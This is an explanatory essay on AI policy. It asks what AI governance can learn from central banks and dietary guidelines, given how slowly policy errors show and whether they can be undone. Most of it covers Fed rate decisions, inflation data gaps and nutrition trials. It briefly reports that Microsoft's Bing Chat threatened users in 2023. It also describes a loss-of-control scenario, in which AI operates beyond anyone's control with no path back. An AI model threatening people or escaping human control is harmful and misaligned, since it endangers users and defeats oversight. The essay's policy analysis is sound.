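# What AI policy can learn from diet and monetary policy, given how fast errors show and whether they can be undone

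## Three kinds of policy made before the science is settled

Policymakers often have to act before scientists agree on what their actions will do. A central bank sets an interest rate without knowing exactly how the economy will respond. Health authorities tell whole populations what to eat, on evidence that nutrition researchers dispute. Governments and companies are now deciding how fast, and under what rules, to build and release artificial intelligence (AI), while experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Central banks and health authorities have made such decisions for decades, some of them mistaken, and people who work on AI policy look to both for lessons. How useful those lessons are depends on how soon errors show and how fully people can undo them.

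A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting an interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, which the Bank of England pays on the money that commercial banks keep with it. When Bank Rate goes up, commercial banks usually charge borrowers more and pay savers more. People then spend less, businesses find it harder to raise prices, and inflation (the rate at which prices rise) comes down. A lower rate has the opposite effect. The Bank of England's *Why have interest rates gone up in the UK?* gives this account and explains that a committee of nine people sets the rate, voting about every six weeks and aiming for the government's 2% inflation target. In the United States the Federal Reserve, or Fed, does the same job through its Federal Open Market Committee, which must also support employment.

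Dietary authorities work mainly by advice. The US Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services have published the Dietary Guidelines for Americans since 1980, according to USDA's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. A 1990 law requires a new edition at least every five years. The law, quoted in the consumer group CSPI's *Reach of Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, also requires every federal agency to promote the guidelines in its food, nutrition and health programs, so the advice reaches people who have never read it. The 2025–2030 edition favours whole foods and calls for a dramatic cut in highly processed ones, according to *Current Dietary Guidelines* from the federal health office ODPHP.

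AI policy has no single committee or instrument. Companies decide when a model is ready, what tests it must pass, and whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model on their own machines. Governments decide what companies must test or disclose, and what they may not do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such practices were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

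### Why none of them can wait for agreement

Leaving an interest rate alone also affects prices, so a central bank has no neutral option while its experts disagree. The Federal Reserve's statement of April 29, 2026 lists one committee member who wanted a cut and three who objected to even hinting at future cuts. Its July statement lists the same three as dissenting in favor of a rise. The committee raised the rate in September, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2026). In October two members wanted to raise it another quarter-point and the rest preferred to wait for more data, as Irwin reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (2026). Members disagree partly because the right rate depends on quantities nobody can observe, such as the natural rate of interest, which would neither speed the economy up nor slow it down.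 Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, think uncertainty about AI's economic effects makes a badly judged policy more likely, according to Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* (2026).

People have to eat whether or not nutrition science is settled, and settling it is hard. Much of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers ask people what they eat and follow their health. People misreport their meals, and people with different diets also tend to live differently, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the food. Trials can avoid that problem, but many are small and short. *Dietary guidelines and health* (Mozaffarian and Forouhi, 2018) lists these among the main criticisms of the field.

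The classic dispute over whether to give advice before the science is settled followed the U.S. Senate's *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), from a committee led by Senator George McGovern. Robert Olson, a nutritionist and paid consultant to the American Egg Board, pleaded for more research before any public announcement. McGovern answered that senators, unlike researchers, don't have the luxury of waiting "until every last shred of evidence is in". The history program BackStory replayed the exchange in its *Segment from Health Nuts*. Mark Hegsted, a nutritionist who backed the Goals, held that the recommended changes carried no nutritional risk. If he was right, acting early could do little harm, and much of the case for early advice depends on that assumption.

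Thirty years later, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle was still answering the argument from Olson's side that government should not give advice based on weak evidence. She replied in the Food Politics post *Do dietary guidelines do more harm than good?* (2008) that the evidence will never be as good as anyone would wish. The 2026 edition has not ended the dispute. Responses that Stanford Medicine collected under *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* range from a welcome by the American Heart Association to CSPI's charge that the guidelines "undercut science". In *Changes in latest Dietary Guidelines for Americans may pose implementation challenges*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, two Harvard researchers saw progress in some areas. Nestle criticized the edition in *Politics trump science in new US dietary guidelines* but pointed out that the long-standing limits on sugar, saturated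 fat and sodium had survived.

For AI, Bengio and colleagues call the problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring too much evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from being produced, since companies have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on them. The reply seems right, but it supports rules that produce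 evidence, which are most of what Casper and colleagues propose, better than it supports limits on what companies may build. Newsom's objection is strongest against those limits.

Experts on diet and monetary policy at least have an established place to disagree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no working mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and proposes borrowing one from climate science. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, a commentary on a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI policy as a field where each group of experts thinks the others are wildly wrong and nobody gets much feedback on their work.

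### Finance and diet as precedents

People who want expert bodies to govern AI look to central banks as a model. In *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023), the radio program Marketplace asked whether AI could use a similar structure, on the grounds that central banks share expertise and a similar outlook, and act on them in a crisis. By the summer of 2026, American proposals drew instead on FINRA, a body funded by the securities industry that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. An article in Lawfare traces the idea from an April proposal, through Google's version in June and an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July, to a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* draws a warning from finance, comparing an industry-funded regulator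 with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

Dietary advice is a looser precedent for AI policy because health policy has formal methods for grading evidence, which AI policy largely lacks. But McGovern's answer to Olson is close to what advocates of early AI regulation argue now.

However, copying an institution does not reproduce the conditions it works under. A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can usually discover the mistake and change the rate while the economy can still recover. A regulator with the same independence, staff and voting rules would do worse if its mistakes took thirty years to appear, or if the worst of them could not be undone.

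### The five steps of error correction

Suppose that a policy is wrong. Five things have to happen before a better policy is doing its work:

1. The effect occurs. A higher interest rate reaches mortgages, then spending, then prices.
2. Somebody measures the effect. Statisticians collect prices and publish an inflation figure.
3. Somebody attributes it to the policy. Economists separate what the rate did from what everything else did.
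4. Policymakers take a new decision.
5. The new decision takes effect, which means passing through the economy, or the population's kitchens, all over again.

Each step takes time. Write the five delays as d₁ to d₅, and let T be the time from the original decision until the harm becomes permanent. Correction in time requires

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ < T.

The first three delays together make up the *feedback lag*, the time between a decision and reliable evidence of whether it was right. *Attribution* means working out how much of an observed outcome the policy caused. This takes additional time, which people who think about policy tend to forget. British inflation stood at 3.5% in September 2026, after the Bank of England had cut its rate from 5.25% to 3.75%. This did not mean the cuts were a mistake, because war in the Middle East had meanwhile pushed up energy prices, which the Bank's rate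 does not control. To judge the cuts, an economist has to estimate what inflation would have been without them.

Because the delays add up, shortening one of them may achieve very little. If dietary advice does harm that takes thirty years to appear, health departments would save at most four years by revising their guidelines every year instead of every five. Something similar holds, on a smaller scale, for the Fed. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced in October 2026 that it would use some meetings to discuss strategy without making rate decisions (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). That may add weeks to the decision step, but the Bank of England's *Monetary policy* estimates that a rate change can take 18 to 24 months to have its full effect. The Fed's committee can also meet off schedule when necessary, as it did to cut rates in January 2008.

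Policymakers can act on a forecast before the effect has occurred. Central banks do this routinely, but their decisions then depend on the forecast. Even when errors show quickly, policymakers may blame the wrong cause, or have good evidence and decline to use it. The US administration set aside its own advisory committee's scientific report before it issued the 2026 dietary guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Updated 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026).

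T is the harder problem, because nobody knows its value in advance and it depends on what one counts as permanent harm, and to whom.

### Three things people call reversible

*Reversibility* is how fully and how quickly someone can undo a decision, its effects or its harm, and what is lost in doing so. People arguing about whether a policy is reversible often misunderstand each other because one side means undoing the decision and the other means undoing the harm.

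Decisions are usually the easiest thing to reverse. The Bank of England cut its rate to 3.75% in December 2025 and had raised it to 4% by the following November, which required only a vote.

The effects of a decision take longer to reverse than the decision itself. An economy slowed by a high interest rate will generally recover after the rate comes down, but not immediately. With AI, some effects may remain permanently even if the decision is reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot recall the copies.

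Reversing a policy does not always undo its harm. The American Academy of Pediatrics once recommended that infants and breastfeeding mothers avoid peanuts, eggs and other foods that might cause allergies. Later research found that eating these foods early protects children, so the advice may have raised the risk that parents were trying to avoid, as the health research organisation AcademyHealth recounts. Pediatricians reversed the advice, and new parents could change what they fed their babies, but the reversal did not help children who had already developed lasting allergies. This case makes Hegsted's assurance that advice carries no nutritional risk look less safe as a general rule.

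The error was corrected too late for that child but in time for society, because researchers were still there to find the mistake and later children benefited. Similarly, when bad advice kills someone, nobody can undo the death, but the society that gave the advice survives to learn from it. T is therefore short if it measures harm to particular people and long if it measures harm to a society's ability to carry on and do better. Some researchers fear an AI catastrophe in which there would be no difference between the two, because nobody would be left in a position to try again. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in nearly those terms, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

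### Hedging and revision

Policymakers can respond in two broad ways to the possibility that a policy may be wrong. *Hedging* means choosing a policy that does tolerably well under several rival accounts of how the world works. *Revision* means changing a policy in response to evidence that arrives after it is adopted.

Suppose a traveller has an hour to reach the airport. The motorway takes 30 minutes if it is clear and 90 if there is a jam, while the old road takes 50 in any traffic. Choosing the old road is hedging, because the traveller gives up 20 minutes on a clear day but catches the plane regardless. Setting off on the motorway with the radio on, ready to turn off if a jam is reported, is revision. This loses no time on a clear day, but it works only if the report comes before the last exit that still leaves time to use the old road, whereas hedging needs no report. Revising a policy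 likewise works only if errors show while there is still time to correct them.

Central banks both hedge against uncertainty and revise their policies. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech given as the Fed's vice chair, Jefferson (2024) describes how economists who doubted every model of the economy hedged by looking for simple interest-rate rules that performed well across many models. Jefferson also warns against following such rules rigidly and wants policymakers to revise policy as the economy changes. A central bank can rely on revision when it expects to meet again within weeks.

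How far the other two fields can do so depends on how quickly their errors show and which of them can be undone. The table is a first sketch, to be refined with evidence. Its AI row is the least satisfactory because it groups rude chatbot replies with a loss of control over AI.

| Field | Feedback lag | Can the decision be reversed? | Can the effect? | Can the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Around one to two years | Yes, at the next meeting | Mostly, over a few years | Partly: some lost jobs and firms do not come back, but the economy does |
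| Dietary advice | Often decades | Yes, in the next edition | Slowly, as habits and food programs change | Not for those who fell ill or died; society learns and continues |
| AI rules and releases | Days for some faults, unknown for the gravest | Usually | Yes for a model on the company's own computers, no for published weights | Often, but on some accounts the worst cases would be permanent for everyone |

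## How central banks discover and undo their errors

On December 10, 2025, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.5% to 3.75%. In September 2026 it reversed the cut. This was its first rate increase in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). Nobody can yet show that the cut was a mistake that the committee noticed and corrected within nine months, though it looks that way. The Fed did not need to know whether it had made a mistake to raise the rate.

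The cut was a close decision. Inflation of 2.8% in September 2025, above the 2% target, was a reason to keep the rate up, but unemployment had risen to 4.4%, which was a reason to lower it. "You've got one tool," Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, told reporters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference* (2025). He said the official count showed employers adding about 40,000 jobs a month since April, but the Fed thought this was too high by about 60,000, so employment was probably shrinking. Nine members voted for the cut, two wanted no change and one wanted a cut twice as large.

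The committee was relying on a forecast. Powell blamed tariffs for most of the excess inflation and expected their effect to peak in early 2026 and then fade, provided no new ones came. The median forecast among the Fed's policymakers put inflation at 2.4% in 2026 and the interest rate at 3.4% by the end of that year. Powell said nobody's main forecast was that the next move would be a rise. In January the Fed left its rate alone and called inflation "somewhat elevated". By April, after war in the Middle East had pushed up the price of energy, it had dropped the "somewhat" and was attributing part of the inflation to energy prices. Its next move was to raise the rate.

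### Six weeks without prices

Measurement is normally among the quickest of the five steps of error correction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the US consumer price index within about two weeks of the end of each month. But when the federal government shut down for lack of funding in autumn 2025, nobody collected prices from October 1 to November 12, according to BLS's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*. BLS cancelled the October index and delayed November's until December 18, after the Fed's last meeting of the year, as Bloomberg Law's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported. The monthly series had run without a gap since 1921. As a result, the Fed set its rate in December using official price figures for September.

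Federal Reserve policymakers judged the job market using private-sector data, the few government figures still coming out, and what businesses and community contacts told them (*Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2025). A few days after the meeting, O'Trakoun (2025) reviewed some possible substitutes for official data in *Phantom Figures* and found them uneven. A weekly index of retail prices follows the official prices of goods reasonably well. Few such indexes cover services, so O'Trakoun looked at pay in service industries, since labour is the largest cost for many of them. State records of unemployment claims miss new workers who have not yet qualified for benefits and people whose benefits have run out.

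Some policymakers would have preferred to wait, since much data was due before the January meeting. Powell warned that those figures might be distorted as well as late, and they were. BLS could not collect October's prices afterward, so it carried September's forward, which tends to understate inflation when prices are rising. BLS had considered other methods, but its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that staff did not want to bring untested judgment into the index at the last minute, because people might have taken it for manipulation.

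BLS's index understated the rise in rents in October 2025 and overstated it in April 2026. BLS checks the rent on each home in its sample every six months, and takes the sixth root of the six-month change to get a monthly change. It carried forward the April rents of homes due for a check in October 2025, so the index showed no change that month. When the same homes came up again in April 2026, BLS applied the six-month formula to twelve months of increases. If rents rise by a steady 0.25% a month, this method shows 0% for October and about 0.5% for April, and the level of rents is too low in between. The actual figures were similar. Haver Analytics (2026) calculated that rents rose 0.5% in April, against an average of 0.2% over the previous six months, and that the distortion probably added 0.1 percentage points to that month's core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

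In November 2026 BLS still could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October, because it had no October 2025 index to compare with, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index Summary* (2026). The shutdown had also interrupted the survey of household spending that supplies the weights for the 2027 index.

This was a mild test of what happens when policymakers lose their feedback. The Fed still had September's figures, several substitutes and a forecast. Powell said everyone on the committee agreed that inflation was too high and the job market had softened, but they disagreed about which was the bigger risk. Another month of price data would probably not have settled that. Repairing the data was harder than making the decision, because a six-week gap distorted the figures for six months and was still causing problems a year later.

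### Monthly prices, quarterly output

Most large economies publish inflation figures monthly. Australia was the last G20 country without a complete monthly index, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS 2025), which made one its main measure of inflation on November 26, 2025. The first month it reported was October 2025, which is missing from the United States' figures. Gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, usually comes out quarterly, and statisticians may revise it for years.

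The Reserve Bank of Australia now has monthly inflation figures, but for now it is still focusing on a quarterly measure of underlying inflation, an average that leaves out the items whose prices moved most (RBA, *The Transition to a Complete Monthly CPI*, 2025). Many prices follow the seasons, and statisticians need at least three years of monthly data to remove that pattern by standard methods. For 46% of what Australian households buy, the monthly data began only in April 2024. Until the monthly record is longer, the bank may see a jump in prices within weeks and still not know whether it is inflation or a seasonal change.

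### How long a rate change takes to reach prices

Even a long and reliable price series does not show what a rate change did. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and rising prices often appear together, and it can look as if one causes the other. Researchers therefore look for rate changes that the state of the economy does not explain, and follow prices afterwards. They usually do this with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that tracks several economic series together over time.

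Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 198 estimates of how many months a rate rise takes to have its largest effect on prices, from 67 studies of 30 countries. After they adjusted for weaknesses in some of the studies, the average was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19. The unadjusted averages were 42 months for the United States and 48 for the euro area, but between 10 and 20 for newer members of the European Union. They argue that banks in large developed economies have more ways to protect themselves against a surprise from the central bank, which delays its effect. Most central banks with an inflation target plan over 12 to 24 months, which is shorter than the adjusted average of 29.

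These averages are less reliable than they look. In about half of the estimates, prices were still falling when the researchers stopped tracking them, often after five years, and Havránek and Rusnák used the last month tracked as the lag. Those estimates average 49 months. The estimates in which prices reached a low point and then levelled off or recovered average 18 months, which is close to what central banks assume.

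*Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation*, by Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, is the largest review so far and covers 409 studies. On a simple average of their results, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates has its largest effect after four to five years, when prices are 0.75% lower. The effect shrinks to about 0.15% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency to publish results that are statistically significant and fit the theory. The Swedish central bank's *Effects of monetary policy in small open economies* (2026) still finds limited consensus on whether the effect differs between types of economy.

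We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much the December 2025 cut could affect prices. If a quarter-point cut has a quarter of the effect of a one-point rise, in the opposite direction, Havránek and Rusnák's average effect of 0.9% implies that the cut would raise prices by a little over 0.2%, with the full effect arriving around May 2028. Enzinger and colleagues' corrected figure implies a rise of about 0.04%, which is equal to the standard error that BLS gives for a single month's change in the index. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a year when petrol prices rose by 37.4%.

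### What the Fed believed in the 1970s

Central banks can also misjudge the state of the economy when they make decisions. The best-documented case is the American inflation of the 1970s.

To set a rate, central bankers want to know the *output gap*, which is the difference between what the economy is producing and what it could sustain without pushing up inflation. A negative gap means that there is room to grow. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule that uses it:

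R = 2 + π + ½(π − 2) + ½y

Here R is the interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, all in per cent. The first 2 is what Taylor took to be the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. Taylor later calculated that interest rates under the rule would have been higher than those the Fed set in the 1970s, and concluded that the Fed would have avoided its inflationary policies by following the rule.

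In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) repeated the calculation using only the figures that were public at the time. The rule then gave rates close to those the Fed chose. Official estimates had shown the economy with a great deal of room to grow. Judged by the data available in 1999, they overstated that room by about two percentage points in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975. The rule gives this estimate a weight of one half, so the errors would have made its interest rate about one point too low in 1969 and more than five points too low in 1975. In the two years before 1974, the first published figures also understated inflation by more than a point.

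Several mistakes contributed to the error. Statisticians had underestimated output after two recessions, which may account for as much as five points of the error in 1975. Economists expected the economy's capacity to keep growing by 4% or more a year, as output had in the 1950s and 1960s, but output grew by only 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. They also thought unemployment could fall to 4% without raising inflation, but later estimates put that threshold at about 6% for the period.

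The rule shows how such an error turns into lasting inflation. When the economy is steady, R equals 2 + π, so the last two terms must cancel, which gives π = 2 − y. A central bank that wrongly believes the gap is −6% will settle at 8% inflation while aiming for 2%. Orphanides found the same belief at the Fed's August 1970 meeting, where the committee split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that the gap would otherwise still be 5.5% to 6% the following spring, and the committee eased.

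It took most of the 1970s to find the error, even though price figures arrived every month. The official estimate of how fast capacity was growing fell from 4.3% a year in 1970 to 4% in 1974, 3.5% in 1977 and 3% in 1979.

Orphanides's result does not prove that bad estimates caused all of the inflation, since there was also an energy crisis. Nor did the Fed always follow the official figures. During 1976 it kept its rate about two points above what the rule required, roughly where the rule would have put it using the figures as revised in January 1977. But estimates remained unreliable after the 1970s. *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, by Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, found that economists at the International Monetary Fund tend to overestimate how much room an economy has to grow, especially in recessions. Their first estimates remain uncertain for several years,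 and little of the later revision is predictable.

### Correcting without knowing the cause

Central banks correct their errors surprisingly well, considering how little they know about the effects of their decisions. This is mainly because they can respond to an outcome without knowing what caused it. Before the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, it did not have to work out how much of the inflation came from tariffs, the war or its own rate cut. Inflation was above target, and a higher rate lowers inflation whatever the cause.

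How far a central bank should raise its rate still depends on what is causing inflation. If tariffs or oil have caused a one-time rise in prices, inflation will fall by itself, and a higher rate eliminates jobs for little benefit. This is partly why economists disagreed when the Fed left its rate alone in October 2026. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reported that one former Fed economist thought further rises could wait, while another thought that waiting was poor risk management with inflation at 4%.

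Adjusting policy in response to its results works only because monetary policy has some fortunate features. The target is a number, and an agency outside the central bank measures it. Central banks can raise or lower the interest rate by any amount, although they usually move it in small steps when they are unsure of its effects. The committee that sets the rate meets every few weeks.

The economy also survives the mistakes. If a central bank waited 29 months for the full effect of a bad decision, and another 29 for the full effect of its replacement, the correction would take about five years. Economies last much longer than that. The United States had high inflation for more than a decade before the Fed brought it down in the early 1980s, causing a deep recession in the process. Orphanides was later able to work out what had gone wrong.

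### What a later rate change cannot restore

A worker who loses a job because the interest rate was too high may find another when the rate comes down, but does not get the lost wages back, and a bankrupt firm usually stays closed. How much of this damage lasts depends on when the error happens. In December 2025 employers were hiring very little, and several policymakers worried that a wave of layoffs could therefore push unemployment up sharply, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. Fighting inflation may also reduce output more than economists used to think. When Enzinger and colleagues correct for publication bias, their measure of the output a country gives up to reduce inflation rises from 1.3 to 1.7, or by about a third.

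When a central bank sets interest rates too low, correcting the error does not reverse the price increases it caused. Returning inflation to 2% only makes prices rise more slowly. In December 2025, Americans told pollsters that high prices were their main worry. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell attributed much of this to the inflation of 2022 and 2023, and said wages would have to outpace prices for some years before people felt better off.

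Inflation can also change what people expect. Workers who expect prices to rise ask for higher wages, and firms that expect higher costs charge more, so the expectation helps cause inflation. Some of the policymakers who opposed the December cut feared that this would happen if inflation stayed above 2% for much longer. Jefferson treats this as a case where a central bank that is unsure should act more strongly, because waiting for better evidence gives the expectation time to take hold. When the Fed left its rate unchanged in October 2026, long-term bond yields rose while short-term ones fell, which Rainey reads as a sign that traders already expect more inflation in the long run.

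The interest rate also has a floor near zero, because savers would withdraw their money and keep it as cash if the rate fell far below that. A central bank that has raised its rate too little can raise it again, but once it has cut to zero it has hardly any room to cut further, which is a reason to insure against deep recessions before they arrive. In late 2008 the Fed cut almost to zero within months, and Jefferson thinks it moved so fast partly because it knew the floor might restrict what it could do later. Central banks that reached the floor turned to unconventional measures, such as buying bonds on a large scale. Holzmann (2025) of Austria's central bank says these had negative side effects.

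Correcting an error quickly also limits the evidence about its effects. Because the Fed reversed its December cut after nine months, nobody can observe what the cut would have done to prices by 2028 had it stayed in place. Central banks quickly see the outcome of their policy in monthly figures, but identifying what caused it requires pooling decades of experience from many countries. Even then, average estimates of how much a one-percentage-point rate rise lowers prices range from 0.15% to 0.9%.

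## How dietary advice is found to be wrong

Health authorities get no monthly figure for how well their dietary advice is working. Most heart attacks follow atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries over decades, and many cancers develop just as slowly. If a government tells people to eat the wrong kind of fat, some of them will have heart attacks twenty years later that they would otherwise have avoided. Many more people will have heart attacks unrelated to the advice, and doctors can't tell which are which. Researchers can only compare how often groups of people who eat differently fall ill.

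In an observational study, the other habits of people who follow dietary advice can make the advice look better than it is. Suppose a vegetable oil has no effect on the heart, and 10% of the people who use it smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else. If 4% of non-smokers and 8% of smokers develop heart disease over ten years, then 44 of every 1,000 oil users will develop it, compared with 52 of every 1,000 other people, and the oil will seem to cut the risk by 15%. Researchers can correct for smoking because they can ask about it, but they cannot fully correct for habits that they measure badly or have not thought of.

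Official advice can make this worse. In *Dietary fats*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Veerman (2016) suggests that the belief in polyunsaturated fats, the kind found in many vegetable oils, may have been self-fulfilling. Health-conscious people may have eaten more of these fats because experts recommended them, and their other good habits may then have made the fats look protective.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because researchers assign people to diets by chance, so the groups start out alike, on average, even in ways nobody measured. But people have to keep to their assigned diets for years, and many don't.

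### A low-fat trial of 48,835 women

The Women's Health Initiative, a federally funded American research programme, ran what was then the largest long-term diet trial. Between 1993 and 1998 it enrolled 48,835 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79. Howard, Van Horn and colleagues (2006) reported the trial's cardiovascular results in *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*.

The researchers assigned 19,541 of the women to a low-fat diet. These women, who had all been getting at least 32% of their calories from fat, were supposed to cut that to 20% and eat more fruit, vegetables and grains. Nutritionists led 18 group sessions for them in the first year and one every three months after that. The other 29,294 women ate as usual and received a copy of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans.

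Over an average of 8.1 years, 559 women on the low-fat diet (0.35% a year) had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, as did 863 women (0.36% a year) in the comparison group. The ratio of the two risks was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.88 to 1.09. So the diet might have lowered the risk by up to 12%, raised it by up to 9%, or had no effect.

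Howard and colleagues did not conclude that fat has no effect on the heart. They had planned the trial assuming that the share of calories from fat would differ between the two groups by 13 percentage points after one year and 11 after nine, and that this would reduce coronary disease by 14%. The actual difference was only about 70% of what they had planned. The comparison group also had about a third less coronary disease than expected, which left fewer cases to count. As a result, even if fat mattered as much as the researchers had assumed, the trial had only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). If 70% of the change in diet brings 70% of the benefit, coronary disease would have fallen by about 10%, which the confidence interval does not rule out.

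The trial also had the wrong target for a test of heart disease. It was mainly about breast and bowel cancer, so it aimed to cut total fat rather than saturated fat, which is common in meat and dairy products and raises blood cholesterol. The women's intake of saturated fat fell by only 2.9 percentage points as a share of their calories, and their LDL cholesterol, the kind doctors most associate with heart disease, hardly fell. Howard and colleagues calculated that a drop this small would lower cardiovascular risk by 2% to 4%, far too little for even this trial to detect.

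Within the low-fat group, women who ate the least saturated fat or the most fruit and vegetables tended to have less coronary disease. But these women had chosen to change their diets more than the others, so the comparison has the same weakness as an observational study. The researchers also looked at 27 subgroups and point out that at least one was likely to show a significant result by chance.

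The cancer results took even longer. *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome* reports that after about 8.5 years the low-fat group had 8% fewer breast cancers, a difference small enough to be chance. *Long-Term Randomized Controlled Trials of Diet Intervention Reports* records that deaths from breast cancer were significantly lower in the low-fat group after a median of 19.6 years. By then the group sessions had been over for about eleven years, and the Dietary Guidelines had gone through roughly four five-yearly reviews since the women joined.

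### Measuring something sooner

Illness takes so long to appear that nutrition researchers often use a *surrogate measure*, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that is too slow or too dangerous to wait for. Blood cholesterol settles at a new level within about two weeks of a change in diet, so researchers can compare diets in a couple of months with a few dozen people. Cancer researchers likewise track whether tumours grow, and AI developers test their models before releasing them.

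It is tempting to think that any measurement that predicts the outcome will do. Stained fingers predict lung cancer, because smokers have them, but scrubbing off the stains does not prevent it. In 1989 Ross Prentice, a statistician who later worked on the Women's Health Initiative, proposed a stricter standard. As *Informed decision-making* explains it, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. For this to hold, the treatment must change the surrogate and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect. If S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment that a person received, then

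risk of illness given S and Z = risk of illness given S alone.

In other words, once you know somebody's cholesterol, knowing which diet they ate should tell you nothing more about their risk.

This fails when the diet affects the heart in some way that bypasses cholesterol. Let a be the diet's effect on cholesterol, b the effect of each unit of cholesterol on deaths, and c the diet's effect on deaths by every other route. Its total effect on deaths is

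a × b + c.

Suppose a diet lowers cholesterol by 30 units, and each unit causes 0.2 deaths per 1,000 people, so the diet prevents six deaths per 1,000 through cholesterol. If something else in the diet causes six deaths per 1,000, the benefit disappears. If it causes nine, the diet adds three deaths per 1,000 even though it improves people's test results. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, a surrogate being a measure used in place of the outcome itself. A surrogate is therefore valid only for a particular way of changing it. Cholesterol may reliably predict how one drug affects deaths but not how a cooking oil does.

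*Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that even a surrogate that meets Prentice's conditions can mislead, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The only sure way to learn the size of c is to run a trial long enough to count the deaths. So researchers can rely on a surrogate only after someone has run the kind of long trial it was meant to replace, at least for similar treatments.

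### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

In 1961 the American Heart Association advised heart attack survivors to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. No randomised trial had yet tested whether this helped them, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*. Short trials suggested that the change lowers cholesterol, and observational studies had found that people with lower cholesterol have less heart disease. The Minnesota Coronary Experiment was an attempt to test whether the change would lower cholesterol and so reduce heart disease and deaths.

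It ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home. The institutions prepared every meal, which largely solved the problem of people abandoning their diets. The 9,423 participants queued in a single line, and servers used coded labels to give each the right tray, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was on which diet. For about half the patients, cooks replaced the usual fats with corn oil and corn-oil margarine, and added oil to the beef, milk and cheese. Saturated fat fell from 18.5% of calories to 9.2%. Linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in corn oil, rose from about 3.4% to 13.2%.

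Cholesterol fell as the investigators had hoped. *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2016) reports a drop of 13.8% among the corn-oil patients who stayed for at least a year, compared with 1.0% in the control group. But the corn-oil patients did not live longer. *Revisiting the diet-heart hypothesis* (Beinortas, Mahtani and Nunan) reports 269 deaths among them and 248 in the control group.

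Ramsden and colleagues also found that each 30 mg/dL fall in a patient's cholesterol was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. This is a correlation among patients rather than a comparison of the two randomised groups, and serious illness can itself lower cholesterol. The correlation was just as strong among control patients, whose diet had barely changed, so illness probably explains at least part of it. The correlation remained after adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure, two signs of frailty, but Ramsden and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the diet from other causes.

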